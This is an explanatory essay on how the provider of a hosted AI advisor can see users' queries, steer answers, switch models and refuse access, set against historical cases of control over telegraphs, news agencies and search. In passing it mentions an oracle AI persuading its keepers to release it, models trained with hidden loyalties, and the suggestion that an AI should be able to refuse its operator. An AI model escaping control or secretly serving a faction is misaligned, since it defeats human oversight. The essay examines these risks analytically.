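# The power of the provider that hosts an AI advisor used by the whole public

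## What a hosted AI advisor is and what its provider controls

A hosted AI advisor is an AI system that answers people's questions from the servers of the organisation that offers it, called the provider. The user's phone sends the question over the internet and displays the reply, while the model runs on the provider's servers. The provider controls those servers, the instructions the model receives with each question, and the choice of model. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude work the same way.

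Every such service runs a language model, a program that takes in text and computes a continuation one fragment of a word at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI does not release the weights of the models behind ChatGPT, so the public can use those models only through OpenAI or a company it has authorized.

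ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), but that figure may count accounts and browsers rather than people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that a 2025 study co-written by OpenAI researchers counted signed-in users by their log-ins and everyone else by browser cookies. Someone who had two accounts, or who returned after clearing their cookies, could be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. Even if a third of the total were duplicates, 800 million people would remain. The 2025 study put weekly users at more than 700 million at the end of July 2025, so if the two counts are comparable, the audience has grown by about 70% in fourteen months.

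Most of these people pay nothing. OpenAI reported more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business seats, in December 2026. That is roughly one in twelve weekly users, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*.

### The path of a question

Suppose an adult on ChatGPT's free plan types into the app: "I have slept badly for a month. Should I ask my doctor for sleeping pills?" About nine steps take place between sending the message and getting the answer. Providers arrange these steps differently and run some at the same time, so the order here is simplified.

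The server first checks whose account the question comes from, which plan it is on and roughly how old its owner is. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, written for advertisers, the company relies for age on what the account holder has stated and, where available, on age-prediction software. Users the system takes for minors see no advertisements and get answers under different rules. For example, OpenAI has told its models to avoid romantic roleplay with under-18s, as TNW's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reported in August 2026. OpenAI also keeps a list of supported countries and can temporarily restrict an account that its misuse safeguards have flagged. At this step the provider can refuse the question before any model processes it.

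The question then enters the query log, the provider's record of what users asked and what the service answered. Encryption protects the message on its way from the phone, but on an ordinary service that protection ends at the provider's servers because the model needs readable text. Some privacy features change only what the account holder sees. In October 2026 OpenAI introduced locked chats, which disappear from the user's history and search until the user enters a PIN. Locking a chat does not change the settings for retention or use in model training, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Within the limits set by law and its own promises, the provider decides what goes into the log, how long it stays there and which employees or programs may open it.

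Next, safety filters screen the text. These are often small models trained to recognise one kind of content, such as instructions for weapons or signs of self-harm. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* (December 2026) describes real-time checks on GPT-5.6 models that may refuse some higher-risk biology and cybersecurity requests or send them for additional checks. OpenAI acknowledges there that the safeguards sometimes catch legitimate requests. The question about sleeping pills would probably pass, but that depends on which topics the provider forbids and what threshold it sets for treating a request as suspicious.

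The provider adds a system prompt before the user's question, so the model receives much more text than the user typed. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the user usually cannot see. It may set the tone, give today's date, list the tools the model can use and name subjects to treat with caution. The provider can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, and the new text applies to every conversation from then on. In the example, one added sentence could be enough to make the answer recommend better sleeping habits before any drug, or omit a particular drug, and the answer would still read fluently.

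The service also adds stored memory, which consists of facts from earlier conversations, preferences the user has written down, and data from other accounts the user has connected. If the user mentioned a heart condition in the spring, advice about pills in the autumn can take account of it. Memory makes the advice better, but it also makes the stored record more revealing. Since September 14, 2026, ChatGPT has been allowed by default to use connected health records whenever they are relevant, without asking each time. OpenAI justified the change by noting that more than 70% of users of its health feature had already chosen this. A user who doesn't want memory used can open a temporary chat, which by default neither uses nor creates it. The provider designs the software that picks which remembered facts to attach to each question.

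The provider chooses which model answers each request, a process called routing. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picked between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the company kept training the router on users' behaviour, including when they switched models by hand, and smaller "mini" models took over once a user reached a usage limit. A month later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test of routing for safety. He said that a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic might switch to another model for a single message and then back, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A month of bad sleep could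 plausibly count as such a topic.

By late 2026 OpenAI had given some of this choice back to paying customers. In September it stopped automatically moving Plus and Pro subscribers from quick answers to slower reasoning, though it kept automatic switching for safety purposes. OpenAI notes that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer changes the level of reasoning on those plans, so subscribers have to pick a level from a menu. Usage limits still move people between models; a subscriber paying $200 a month who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro continues on GPT-5.6, at a medium level of reasoning. In a workplace, an administrator can also redirect the automatic router to a smaller reasoning model for the whole organisation, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

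The free user in the example has no such menu. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that it was making GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model of its family, the default for everyone on the Free and Go plans within a week. (Go is a paid plan below Plus.) A "Think" button gives the same model more time. It is a little unclear which model those users have now. OpenAI promised them GPT-6 Luna in its release notes for October 7, but its December help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna. This may just be a delayed rollout or an outdated paragraph, but free users have little evidence of which model they are using besides what OpenAI publishes and what ChatGPT replies when asked.

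Model substitution means serving a different model from the one named to the user, such as a small model when the screen names a large one. A service that offers an "automatic" option and picks a small model is routing the request, because it hasn't named a different model.

The model then computes its answer. The provider's influence on this step comes mostly from training, when the developer chose the data and rewarded some kinds of reply over others. Training can build habits into the model's weights, such as recommending a doctor or refusing certain requests, and later edits to the system prompt don't fully remove them. A provider that trained the model made these choices itself, while one that hosts another developer's model inherits them and can add to them by further training.

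Output filters check the text as it appears. They can cut an answer off, replace it with a refusal or attach a warning. A newer kind also checks the model's actions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring for cases where the model, working as an agent, may have misread the user's instructions. If the monitor detects such a case, the conversation may pause or stop until the user has reviewed it.

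Finally, the provider controls how answers are displayed and whether ads appear with them. Since October 2026, ChatGPT can present an answer as plain text, a diagram, a side-by-side comparison or a small interactive tool, and the software can choose the format without being asked. Free and Go users may also see ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets the conversation across several turns so that the system can run an auction and place an ad. OpenAI says in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that it always labels ads, keeps them separate from answers, lets no advertiser see private conversations and does not let advertising influence ChatGPT's answers. It also aims to keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable or sensitive conversations, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in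 ChatGPT* (2026). Whether an ad appears under advice on sleeping pills therefore depends on how OpenAI's software classifies the conversation.

Some questions reach a hosted model through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model. Companies that build products such as homework helpers or legal assistants often use one. The developer writes its own system prompt and chooses the model. OpenAI offers developers three versions of GPT-5.6 through its API, two of which users cannot select in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation. A company that passes its users' requests on to a model hosted elsewhere is a reseller. Its users depend on two organisations, since the reseller and the host can each read the question, alter the input or output, and refuse to serve them.

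### Four powers

The nine steps come down to four things a provider can do.

The provider can see users' queries in the log and the stored memory, and through the filters, the router and the advertising system, which all process the text of the conversation.

The provider can change the advisor's answers through training, the system prompt, the selection of memories, the output filters and the display. Much of this is a normal part of making a product, and an advisor with no instructions or filters would serve most people badly. Steering is the narrower practice of shaping answers to move users toward a view or a purchase that serves the provider or a third party.

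The provider can choose the model. This is another way to change answers, but it deserves separate mention because a user may have paid for a particular model, and because switching models can alter the quality of every answer without any change to the instructions.

The provider can also limit or refuse access to a person, a plan, a country or a kind of question. Limits can differ between users. Earlier in 2026, the allowance on ChatGPT's free plan could vary with the user's market, their usage and the load on the system, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. By December, free users had unlimited everyday text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse. A refusal harms a user more when the account holds years of conversations and connected records. The switching cost is the money, time or stored history a user loses by moving to another provider.

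A government can use each of these powers through the provider. It can order the company to hand over a query log, or to keep one it would otherwise delete. It can issue a content mandate, which is a rule on what an AI service must or must not say. It can forbid a model or delay its release, which leaves the router fewer models to choose from. It can also make the company close an account or withdraw from a territory. The app looks the same whether the company or a government made the decision, so the user cannot tell which it was unless the provider discloses the order or the law makes it public.

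### Four arrangements

With some AI advisors, no single organisation holds all four powers. The table shows what the organisation running the service can still do under each of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | See queries | Change answers | Choose the model | Limit or refuse access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, hosted by its maker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight model, hosted by another company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but other hosts can offer the same model |
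| Hosted service built so that the provider cannot read queries | No, if the design holds | Yes, though users may be able to detect some changes | Yes, though users may be able to detect a switch | Yes |
| Local use | No | No | No | No |

In the second row, the company that hosts an open-weight model holds these powers, rather than the developer that published the weights. The host can log questions and write a system prompt, just as OpenAI can, while the developer does not see the traffic. Users gain a choice of hosts, because any company with the hardware can offer the same model, subject to its licence.

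Services of the third kind usually run the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor designed so that the machine's owner cannot read its contents. The user's device can first request an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the software it is running. The device encrypts the question so that only the sealed part can decrypt it. The attestation would reveal a changed model or filter if the provider has included that component in what the hardware measures and someone outside the company checks. The provider still writes the software and can switch the service off.

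Local use means running a model on hardware that the user controls, with no provider involved. A question about sleeping pills stays on that hardware, and the model doesn't change until the user replaces it. A government that wanted the log would have to get it from the user. However, the weights still reflect the developer's training choices, and the developer can decline to publish the next version. The user also has to buy the hardware and accept the capability gap, which is how much less capable the best open-weight models are than the best hosted ones.

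## The theoretical case that access for everyone leaves power with the provider

Years before ChatGPT existed, philosophers were writing about machines that only answer questions, which they called oracle AIs. An oracle returns only text and has no robot arms or bank account, so it looked like a relatively safe way to build something more intelligent than people. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

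Most of that danger came from the machine, which might talk its keepers into releasing it. The oracle's owners got much less attention. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion paper, mentions in only half a sentence that owners could use an oracle selfishly or destructively. The safeguards it describes limit what the oracle can reach, shape its goals or try to catch it misbehaving, but none restrains the owner. One of the paper's arguments for oracles depends on leaving the owner out. In that argument, libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build a different autonomous AI, but they would all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. That definition doesn't cover who may ask questions, who reads them or who passes on the answers.

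Bostrom gave more weight to the oracle's owner in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares the oracle with a "genie", which carries out one command and waits for the next, and a "sovereign", which pursues long-range aims without further orders. The oracle is the easiest of the three to confine. But Bostrom argues that even an oracle that works exactly as intended would give immense power, perhaps a decisive advantage, to its operator, who might be corrupt or unwise. Designers could in principle build a sovereign that favours no person or group. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, therefore lists dependence on a single human among the reasons why the ranking of the three by safety is less obvious than it seems. Bostrom adds that a good deal could depend on the procedure for choosing questions and releasing answers.

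Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2014) asked why an oracle's operator should worry anyone more than the designers of other kinds of AI, who could give their systems goals that favour themselves. The question is fair, and it also applies to the developers of open-weight models. But an oracle's operator doesn't need to give it such goals, because controlling what goes into and comes out of a perfectly honest oracle is enough.

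### From one operator to a billion users

Bostrom's operator could keep the oracle for a small circle, while almost everyone can use a hosted advisor. Open access seems to remove the problem, because nobody gains a private advantage from a machine that anyone can consult.

If every user gets the same model with the same limits, users are equal in what they receive, but their relation to the provider hasn't changed. The provider can see everyone's conversations, while each user sees only their own, so it can learn things no single user knows, such as which illness people in a region have started asking about or which company's employees are looking for new jobs. Users can reject an answer, but the provider can change it for all of them before they see it. The provider can also shut down and leave every user without an advisor, whereas when a user leaves, the provider loses only one customer.

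Biases also add up when everyone uses the same advisor. A town's hundred doctors have different prejudices, many of which cancel out across the population, but one sentence added to a system prompt pushes every answer in the same direction. If a change moved one user in a thousand, it would move 800,000 people out of 800 million, and hardly any of them would have reason to suspect it. Experiments have to show whether answers move people that much. Opening the service to more people therefore adds to the provider's power, because the provider logs more queries and each edit reaches more users.

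Universal access can help prevent a small group from using AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies exclusive access to the most capable systems as one of the main risk factors for such a seizure. If rivals, courts and journalists can use the same model, the group loses that advantage. But the provider decides whether the public gets the same model, and it could keep its best system for itself or for a favoured customer.

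### Power that the provider never uses

In the philosopher Philip Pettit's view, a provider can reduce its users' freedom even if it has never abused any of these powers. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) compares three accounts of when a choice is free. For Thomas Hobbes, a person is unfree only when something blocks the option they want. Isaiah Berlin required every option to be open, like a row of unlocked doors, including those the person doesn't want. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will. Even if all the doors stay open, the person walks through only because the doorkeeper allows it. Pettit calls this standby control and counts it as a loss of freedom, however kind the doorkeeper is.

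This condition is called domination. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the theory to AI, quotes Pettit's 1996 definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices the other is in a position to make.

Interference here includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or misrepresenting it through deception or manipulation. The sleepless user from the earlier example remains free to ask a doctor for pills, but the provider could at any time have the advisor exaggerate the pills' risks. Pettit doesn't count an offer that a person can turn down as interference, because it only adds an option. A labelled advertisement with a discount or a filter that the user can switch off would therefore not be interference, but a recommendation that a drug company had secretly paid for would be. A filter that the provider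 imposes counts as a hindrance even when it is justified and the user is glad of it, because Pettit separates whether something reduces freedom from whether it is right.

Critics think this theory finds domination everywhere, since almost any stranger in the street could hit you. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a rival account of freedom, argue that the effect of a power on freedom depends on how likely its holder is to use it, so a power that will almost certainly never be used takes away very little. Part of the answer is that the theory is about power that can be used with impunity. The stranger has to worry about witnesses and the police, while a provider that edits a hidden instruction may face neither. The theory is therefore most persuasive about the powers to read queries and change answers, which users can't observe, and less persuasive about the power to withdraw the service,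 which everyone would notice within minutes.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems are no longer mere instruments of existing institutions but act as centres of power themselves, a fourth actor in society beside people, states and enterprises. If so, a theory about providers doesn't account for influence that nobody at the company chose. For example, a model might favour one remedy simply because its training texts did. In Pettit's terms this isn't domination, because it doesn't result from anyone's will. But once a provider knows of the bias and can correct it, it has to choose whether to do so. With a hosted advisor, at least, an organisation can still rewrite the instructions or switch the model off, so it is the obvious one to hold accountable.

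### Leaving, complaining and trusting

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are badly served by an organisation can leave ("exit") or complain in order to change things ("voice"). Both depend on people noticing that something is wrong. Buyers of a bad washing machine discover the same fault and can compare notes, but an advisor writes each answer afresh for one person in private, so someone who gets a slanted answer has no obvious equivalent to compare it with.

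Hirschman also showed that exit can weaken voice. His example was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly even though it competed with lorries. The customers who cared most about quality had switched to the roads, leaving the railway with those least likely to complain. The provider of an AI advisor could lose its most alert users in the same way and then face less pressure. Exit also achieves little if every competitor has the same defect, because dissatisfied customers only move from one firm to another.

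Patients tell doctors private facts and have little means of checking their advice, so the law imposes duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty on doctors. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin drew on such professions to argue that online companies that invite similar trust should owe similar, though narrower, duties. His argument fits an AI advisor fairly well, perhaps better than the social networks he was writing about, because people ask it the questions they used to take to doctors and lawyers. A duty of confidentiality would restrict what the provider does with the log, and a duty of loyalty would forbid the provider to steer users.

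Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that company directors already owe duties to shareholders. A business that depends on advertising would have to be loyal both to its users and to investors who profit from influencing those users. They also feared that the idea would draw attention away from the companies' market power. A duty to users also gives a provider little protection against a government that orders it to break that duty.

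### When covert steering would pay

If Carter and Kramer are right that probability is what counts, the provider's incentives need a closer look. A simple inequality, purely illustrative, captures the main ones. Covert steering pays when

G > d × s × V

where G is the gain from steering, d the chance of detection, s the share of users who would then leave, and V the value of the business. The formula assumes that losing a given share of users costs the same share of the value.

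Suppose a provider is worth $10 billion, has a 10% chance of being caught making a secret deal, and would lose 5% of its users if caught. It would then lose $500 million, so its expected loss is $50 million, and any secret deal worth more than that would be profitable. With the same percentages, a provider worth $500 billion would need a gain of more than $2.5 billion, so a large company has more to lose. But its users may also have fewer good alternatives, which lowers the share who would leave.

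Researchers can estimate d, at least roughly, from audits and tests of whether people notice steering, and s from records of how many customers change provider.

The formula fits some motives better than others. A provider's owner who wants to swing an election may not value the result in dollars. A government order changes the comparison because refusing also brings a loss. If refusing means losing a market worth $1 billion, a purely commercial provider complies on these numbers. An employee who changes the system secretly for a bribe keeps the money while the shareholders bear the loss, so a high V barely deters them.

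### Replies to the argument

Competition should raise both d and s, since users can switch providers and compare answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests putting the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate, because a lie would succeed only if they all happened to choose the same one. Comparing rival providers' answers could expose lies in the same way, but this fails when their errors share a cause, such as the same government order given to all of them or a single model resold through several apps.

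The same paper proposes checking a random sample of answers, chosen only after the oracle has given them so that it can't prepare for the test. The same arithmetic applies to providers. If a provider slants one answer in a hundred and inspectors recognise every slanted answer they see, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it slants only one in 10,000, targeting a few important people, the chance falls to 3%. The proposal also assumes that inspectors could solve the questions themselves, but many requests for advice have no single correct answer.

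Concern for its reputation can restrain a provider through its employees as well as its users, because someone has to write the hidden instruction, and colleagues may see it and go to a newspaper. This is a good check on any scheme that needs hundreds of people, but a one-line change to a system prompt may need only two or three. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that as AI takes over more of an institution's work, its leaders depend less on staff who might refuse or leak. They also describe hidden loyalties, where someone trains a model to appear neutral while it secretly serves a person or faction. The company's own management might not know about this. A comment under Bayesian Investor's review explains that inspection is harder in such cases because inspectors have to find flaws that someone hid on purpose, rather than the accidental flaws they would look for in honest work.

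The law can add a fine, F, so that the condition becomes G > d × (s × V + F). In the example, a $500 million fine doubles the expected loss to $100 million. Doubling the chance of detection would also double the expected loss, without a fine. This supports rules that require providers to keep a record of changes to their system prompts and let outsiders inspect the record. These measures don't help much when the government that enforces the law wants the steering.

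A provider could control a huge number of conversations without staff reading them, because one instruction in the system prompt can apply to them all. The software that already sorts messages for safety or advertising could also select which ones to alter. Control does become less precise with volume, since a model may apply a hidden instruction badly or repeat it to a curious user, and with a billion users there are many chances for that to happen.

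People who defend hosting on safety grounds accept that the provider has this power and argue that it should. A host can refuse to help someone make a pathogen, notice a pattern of attempted attacks and withdraw a faulty model within hours, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This is probably the best reason for keeping capable models on a provider's servers. It supports letting the provider refuse dangerous requests and keep some records for that purpose, but not letting it secretly slant advice about sleeping pills. The provider can use the same logs and filters for either purpose, so users have to trust it about how it is using them.

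One possible remedy is to let the model refuse its operator's commands. In the comments on *Superintelligence 15*, the science writer Clay Farris Naff imagined an aggressive, narcissistic man in charge of an oracle and concluded that an AI should have enough autonomy to reject a genocidal command. This would protect the public from a sudden change in the provider's intentions, but only if the provider had trained the model to refuse and couldn't later undo that training.

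### What theory cannot settle

These arguments establish that a provider has the means to steer users and, under some conditions, a motive. They don't supply values for G, d or s, and the result depends heavily on them. The $10 billion provider's expected loss is $5 million if d is 1% and $450 million if d is 90%. Theory also can't settle how much a slanted answer changes what people do. If the effect is tiny, G is small and few providers would bother to slant answers.

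Known cases alone can't show how often covert steering happens, because successful covert steering leaves no public record. If the chance of detection were 10%, the public would hear of about one case in ten. The number of exposed cases is therefore a minimum, and finding none would be weak evidence that steering never happens.

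## Historical cases of control over telegraphs, news agencies and search

Older information services have existed long enough for some of their secrets to come out, through files that legislators subpoenaed, executives' testimony in court and letters that historians later read. Historians write more about scandals than about quiet years, so their work can't show how often abuse occurred. It does show which powers companies and governments used, how long the secrets lasted and what limited the abuse.

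### Western Union and the election of 1876

In 1866 Western Union absorbed its two largest American rivals, and in the following decade it carried most of the country's telegrams. Its main partner was the Associated Press (AP), an alliance of newspapers that shared the cost of gathering news. AP got cheap use of the wires, and its members kept their business away from rival telegraph companies. Newspapers outside the alliance had few ways to get national news on the day it happened. Western Union also kept a copy of each telegram, which anyone with a contact inside the company could read, according to History News Network. In May 1861 the US government had sent marshals into telegraph offices in major cities to seize copies of a year's telegrams, according to *Reversing the Whispering Gallery of Dionysius* (Jepsen, 2014).

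In November 1876 the Democrat Samuel Tilden won the popular vote by almost 250,000 votes over the Republican Rutherford Hayes, but both parties claimed the electoral votes of South Carolina, Florida and Louisiana. Hayes eventually became president by one electoral vote. In *The Master Switch*, the legal scholar Tim Wu argues that Western Union and AP both wanted this result. According to a passage reproduced on WordHelp, two of the reasons were that Hayes was a close friend of William Henry Smith, AP's main political operator, and that the telegraph industry had enjoyed a special relationship with the Republican Party since the Civil War.

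The friendship is well documented, but what the companies did on election night is much less certain. History News Network repeats a claim that Western Union leaked a Democratic telegram to the pro-Hayes *New York Times* to keep Hayes from conceding. According to HarpWeek, however, two Democratic chairmen themselves wired the *Times* to ask how many electoral votes it gave Tilden, and an editor there, John Reid, concluded that they were unsure of winning. If so, the *Times* needed no leak to learn of the Democrats' doubts. The historian Ari Hoogenboom, in *Disputed Election*, also mentions a hint of Democratic uncertainty. He adds that the Republican Daniel Sickles had already telegraphed party leaders in the doubtful states, urging them to hold on, though any paying customer could have sent such telegrams.

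The evidence for a later leak is better. During the dispute, Congress subpoenaed telegrams from Western Union, which handed over thousands after some resistance. Copies then reached the *New York Tribune*, a Republican newspaper, which published them in 1878. According to *American Heritage*, they revealed that Democrats had tried to bribe the boards that certified the votes. The company's archive therefore helped one party against the other, but it is hard to say whether the company intended this, because Congress had subpoenaed the telegrams. Another *American Heritage* article notes that a committee House Democrats set up that year to discredit Hayes found nothing of substance against him.

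Customers could protect their messages somewhat by using codes, though the *Tribune* broke the ones the Democrats had used. The financier Jay Gould built a rival network, used it to weaken Western Union and took control of the company in 1881. Congress acted only in 1910, when it made interstate telegraph companies common carriers, which must serve everyone at reasonable rates without favouring some customers.

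### Britain's cables and the Zimmermann telegram

Before the First World War, a government that wanted to send a message overseas usually needed a British cable. An enemy would have had to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, according to the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, and British companies owned most of the equipment for cutting or repairing them. Germany depended on far fewer lines. Britain had planned since 1912 to attack them at the start of a war, according to a history published by the U.S. Department of Defense. In August 1914 the cable ship *Alert* cut off almost all of Germany's communications with the outside world within hours, as the BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One* recounts. (The Defense Department's history names a different ship, the *Telconia*.)

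Britain also placed censors at the cable companies' stations, including Porthcurno in Cornwall, where Atlantic lines came ashore. Cutting Germany's own cables complemented this censorship by pushing German messages onto lines where Britain could read them.

In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance to Mexico in case the United States entered the war. According to EHNE, his coded telegram went from Berlin to Copenhagen, then by submarine cable to Britain and across the Atlantic on British lines, reaching the German embassy in Washington on January 19. The United States had let Germany use its diplomatic channel for peace talks, so in intercepting the telegram Britain was also reading American diplomatic traffic. The Admiralty's codebreakers, known as Room 40, deciphered the message.

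Britain gave the text to President Wilson on February 24, five weeks after it had crossed the Atlantic. Britain had obtained a second copy in Mexico City to hide where it had found the first. *The Zimmermann Telegram and Room 40* (2017), on a British government history site, explains that some Americans suspected a forgery until Zimmermann admitted writing the telegram. The United States declared war on April 6. How much the telegram contributed is debatable, since German submarines were also sinking American ships. The public learned in the 1920s how Britain had really obtained the telegram.

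Long-distance radio gradually reduced the power Britain got from controlling the cables, because other countries could send messages without them. But anyone with a suitable receiver could pick up the signals, so senders depended even more on their codes.

### Project SHAMROCK

After the Second World War, RCA Global, ITT World Communications and Western Union's international business carried most telegrams between the United States and other countries. All three were giving messages to the government, so a customer who switched between them gained no privacy.

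From August 1945 to May 1975, the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors obtained copies of many international telegrams under a programme called SHAMROCK, according to the *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports* (1976) of the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church. The committee heard in November 1975 that RCA and ITT handed over most of their international traffic and the NSA picked out what it wanted, while Western Union sorted its own and supplied only the messages of certain foreign targets and all messages to one country. The companies had understood at the start that the agency would use only the messages of foreign intelligence targets. But once RCA and ITT supplied magnetic tape instead of paper, the NSA could search it by computer for the names of Americans on a watch list. In the programme's final years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams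 a month.

The companies knew the risk, so they asked for assurances that the government would protect them from legal trouble, and they discussed the matter again with defense secretaries in 1947 and 1949. They also decided at the outset to keep no documents. SHAMROCK stayed secret for almost thirty years, even though it needed staff at three companies and a large agency.

Congressional investigators exposed the NSA's interception of telegrams in 1975, despite resistance from the administration. When a House subcommittee was about to hold a hearing, Attorney General Edward Levi came in person to ask for a delay. The members went ahead, and within hours the Church Committee reversed an earlier decision and voted for public hearings on the NSA. Secrecy continued to obstruct the investigation in March 1976, when Western Union International cited an order from the President in refusing a subpoena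 at the House Subcommittee on Government Information and Individual Rights' *Hearing on the Interception of Non-Verbal Communications* (1976).

Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, before the public hearings. The lasting reform was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which required the government to seek approval from a special court for much of its national-security surveillance inside the United States.

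### News agencies

News agencies wrote the news that telegraph companies carried. In 1870 Reuters of London, Havas of Paris and Wolff of Berlin divided up much of the world. Each had the exclusive right to sell news in its territory and exchanged reports with the other two. Reuters took the British Empire and much of East Asia, Havas took France and southern Europe, and Wolff took Germany, Scandinavia and Russia. The Associated Press later joined as a junior partner. Telegrams from abroad were expensive, so a newspaper that didn't buy from its local agency had to pay for its own correspondents or go without much foreign news.

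The agencies could choose which events to report and how to describe them. Kent Cooper, who ran AP from 1925, complained in *Barriers Down* (1942) that Reuters and Havas had shown the world an America of lynchings and odd crimes. He also wrote that in 1914 a Buenos Aires newspaper asked AP for German war bulletins, which Havas would not supply, and that AP's contract with the other agencies prevented it from helping. Cooper was an interested party, since he wanted AP to sell news abroad. The historian Jonathan Silberstein-Loeb is more sympathetic to the cartel. In *The International Distribution of News* (2014), he argues that exclusive rights help agencies pay for reporting that anyone could copy once a newspaper had printed it.

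Editors knew about the cartel, but their readers couldn't see which reports an agency had left out. Competition did much to break up the cartel. United Press, founded in 1907, stayed outside it and sold news in its territories, which gave AP a reason to want the same freedom. AP won that freedom from Reuters in 1934.

In the United States, AP ran its own exclusive system. More than 1,200 newspapers belonged to it, and members could not sell its news to outsiders. The by-laws let almost any newspaper join, but a competitor of an existing member needed a majority vote and had to pay a large fee. In 1942 the members rejected the *Chicago Sun*, a new rival of the *Chicago Tribune*. The government sued, and most of the evidence came from AP's published by-laws.

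AP argued that newspapers it turned away could subscribe to other agencies and that the First Amendment protected AP's choice of members. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court rejected both arguments, five to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the freedom to publish does not include a freedom to combine to stop others from publishing. AP could still set conditions for membership, but it could no longer count competition with a member against an applicant. The ruling gave more newspapers access to AP's reports but did not change who wrote them. Similarly, opening an AI advisor to everyone leaves the provider in control of the answers.

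### AOL's search logs

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches that some 650,000 of its users had made over three months. Many had used AOL's search because it came with their internet service, though they could easily have used another search engine. AOL released the data to help academic researchers, after replacing each account name with a number.

The number stayed the same across all of a person's searches, so anyone could link them. *New York Times* reporters looked at user 4417749, who had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular subdivision and several people called Arnold. The reporters combined these searches to identify Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers. She had also searched about numb fingers and a dog that urinated on everything.

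This case became known within days because AOL itself had put the file on a public website. The company withdrew it and apologised, and its chief technology officer left, but other people had already copied the data. AOL had no wish to harm its users, but it exposed them by misjudging what counts as anonymous. Courts now demand conversation logs from AI providers too. Removing names from those logs may protect people even less, because people often give an AI advisor several paragraphs about themselves, whereas AOL's users typed a few words at a time.

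### Google search

Google handled 80% of American search queries in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020, while Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had 6%, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), citing the trial court's findings. Most people search from a bar or box already on their phone or browser, and few change the setting, though anyone could type another search engine's address. Google paid Apple, Samsung, phone carriers and others to make its search engine the default. These payments reached $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times all its other search costs combined.

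The deals also affected the quality of search results, because a search engine improves by recording what people search for and which results they choose. More users give it more data, which improves the results and attracts more users and advertising money. Google could spend that money on the next round of default deals.

The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and the trial made the scale of the payments public. Staff chats were harder to recover because Google had let them disappear for years after it had a duty to preserve them. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in search and in the text advertisements beside the results. The finding concerned the default deals and did not establish that Google slanted its results. Researchers have studied in experiments how slanted results would affect voters.

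Google denies breaking the law and argues on appeal that Apple and Mozilla picked it because it gave their users the best experience and earned them the most advertising money, as MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports. The government answers that even a company with the best product may not block its rivals from the main way of reaching customers.

Mehta decided the remedies in September 2025 and put them into a final judgment that December. They fell well short of what the government wanted. Google keeps its Chrome browser and may still pay to be the default search engine, as long as its partners can change defaults every year. Mehta feared that banning these payments would hurt the companies that receive them. A ban might deprive small browser makers of revenue and raise phone prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal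 Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*.

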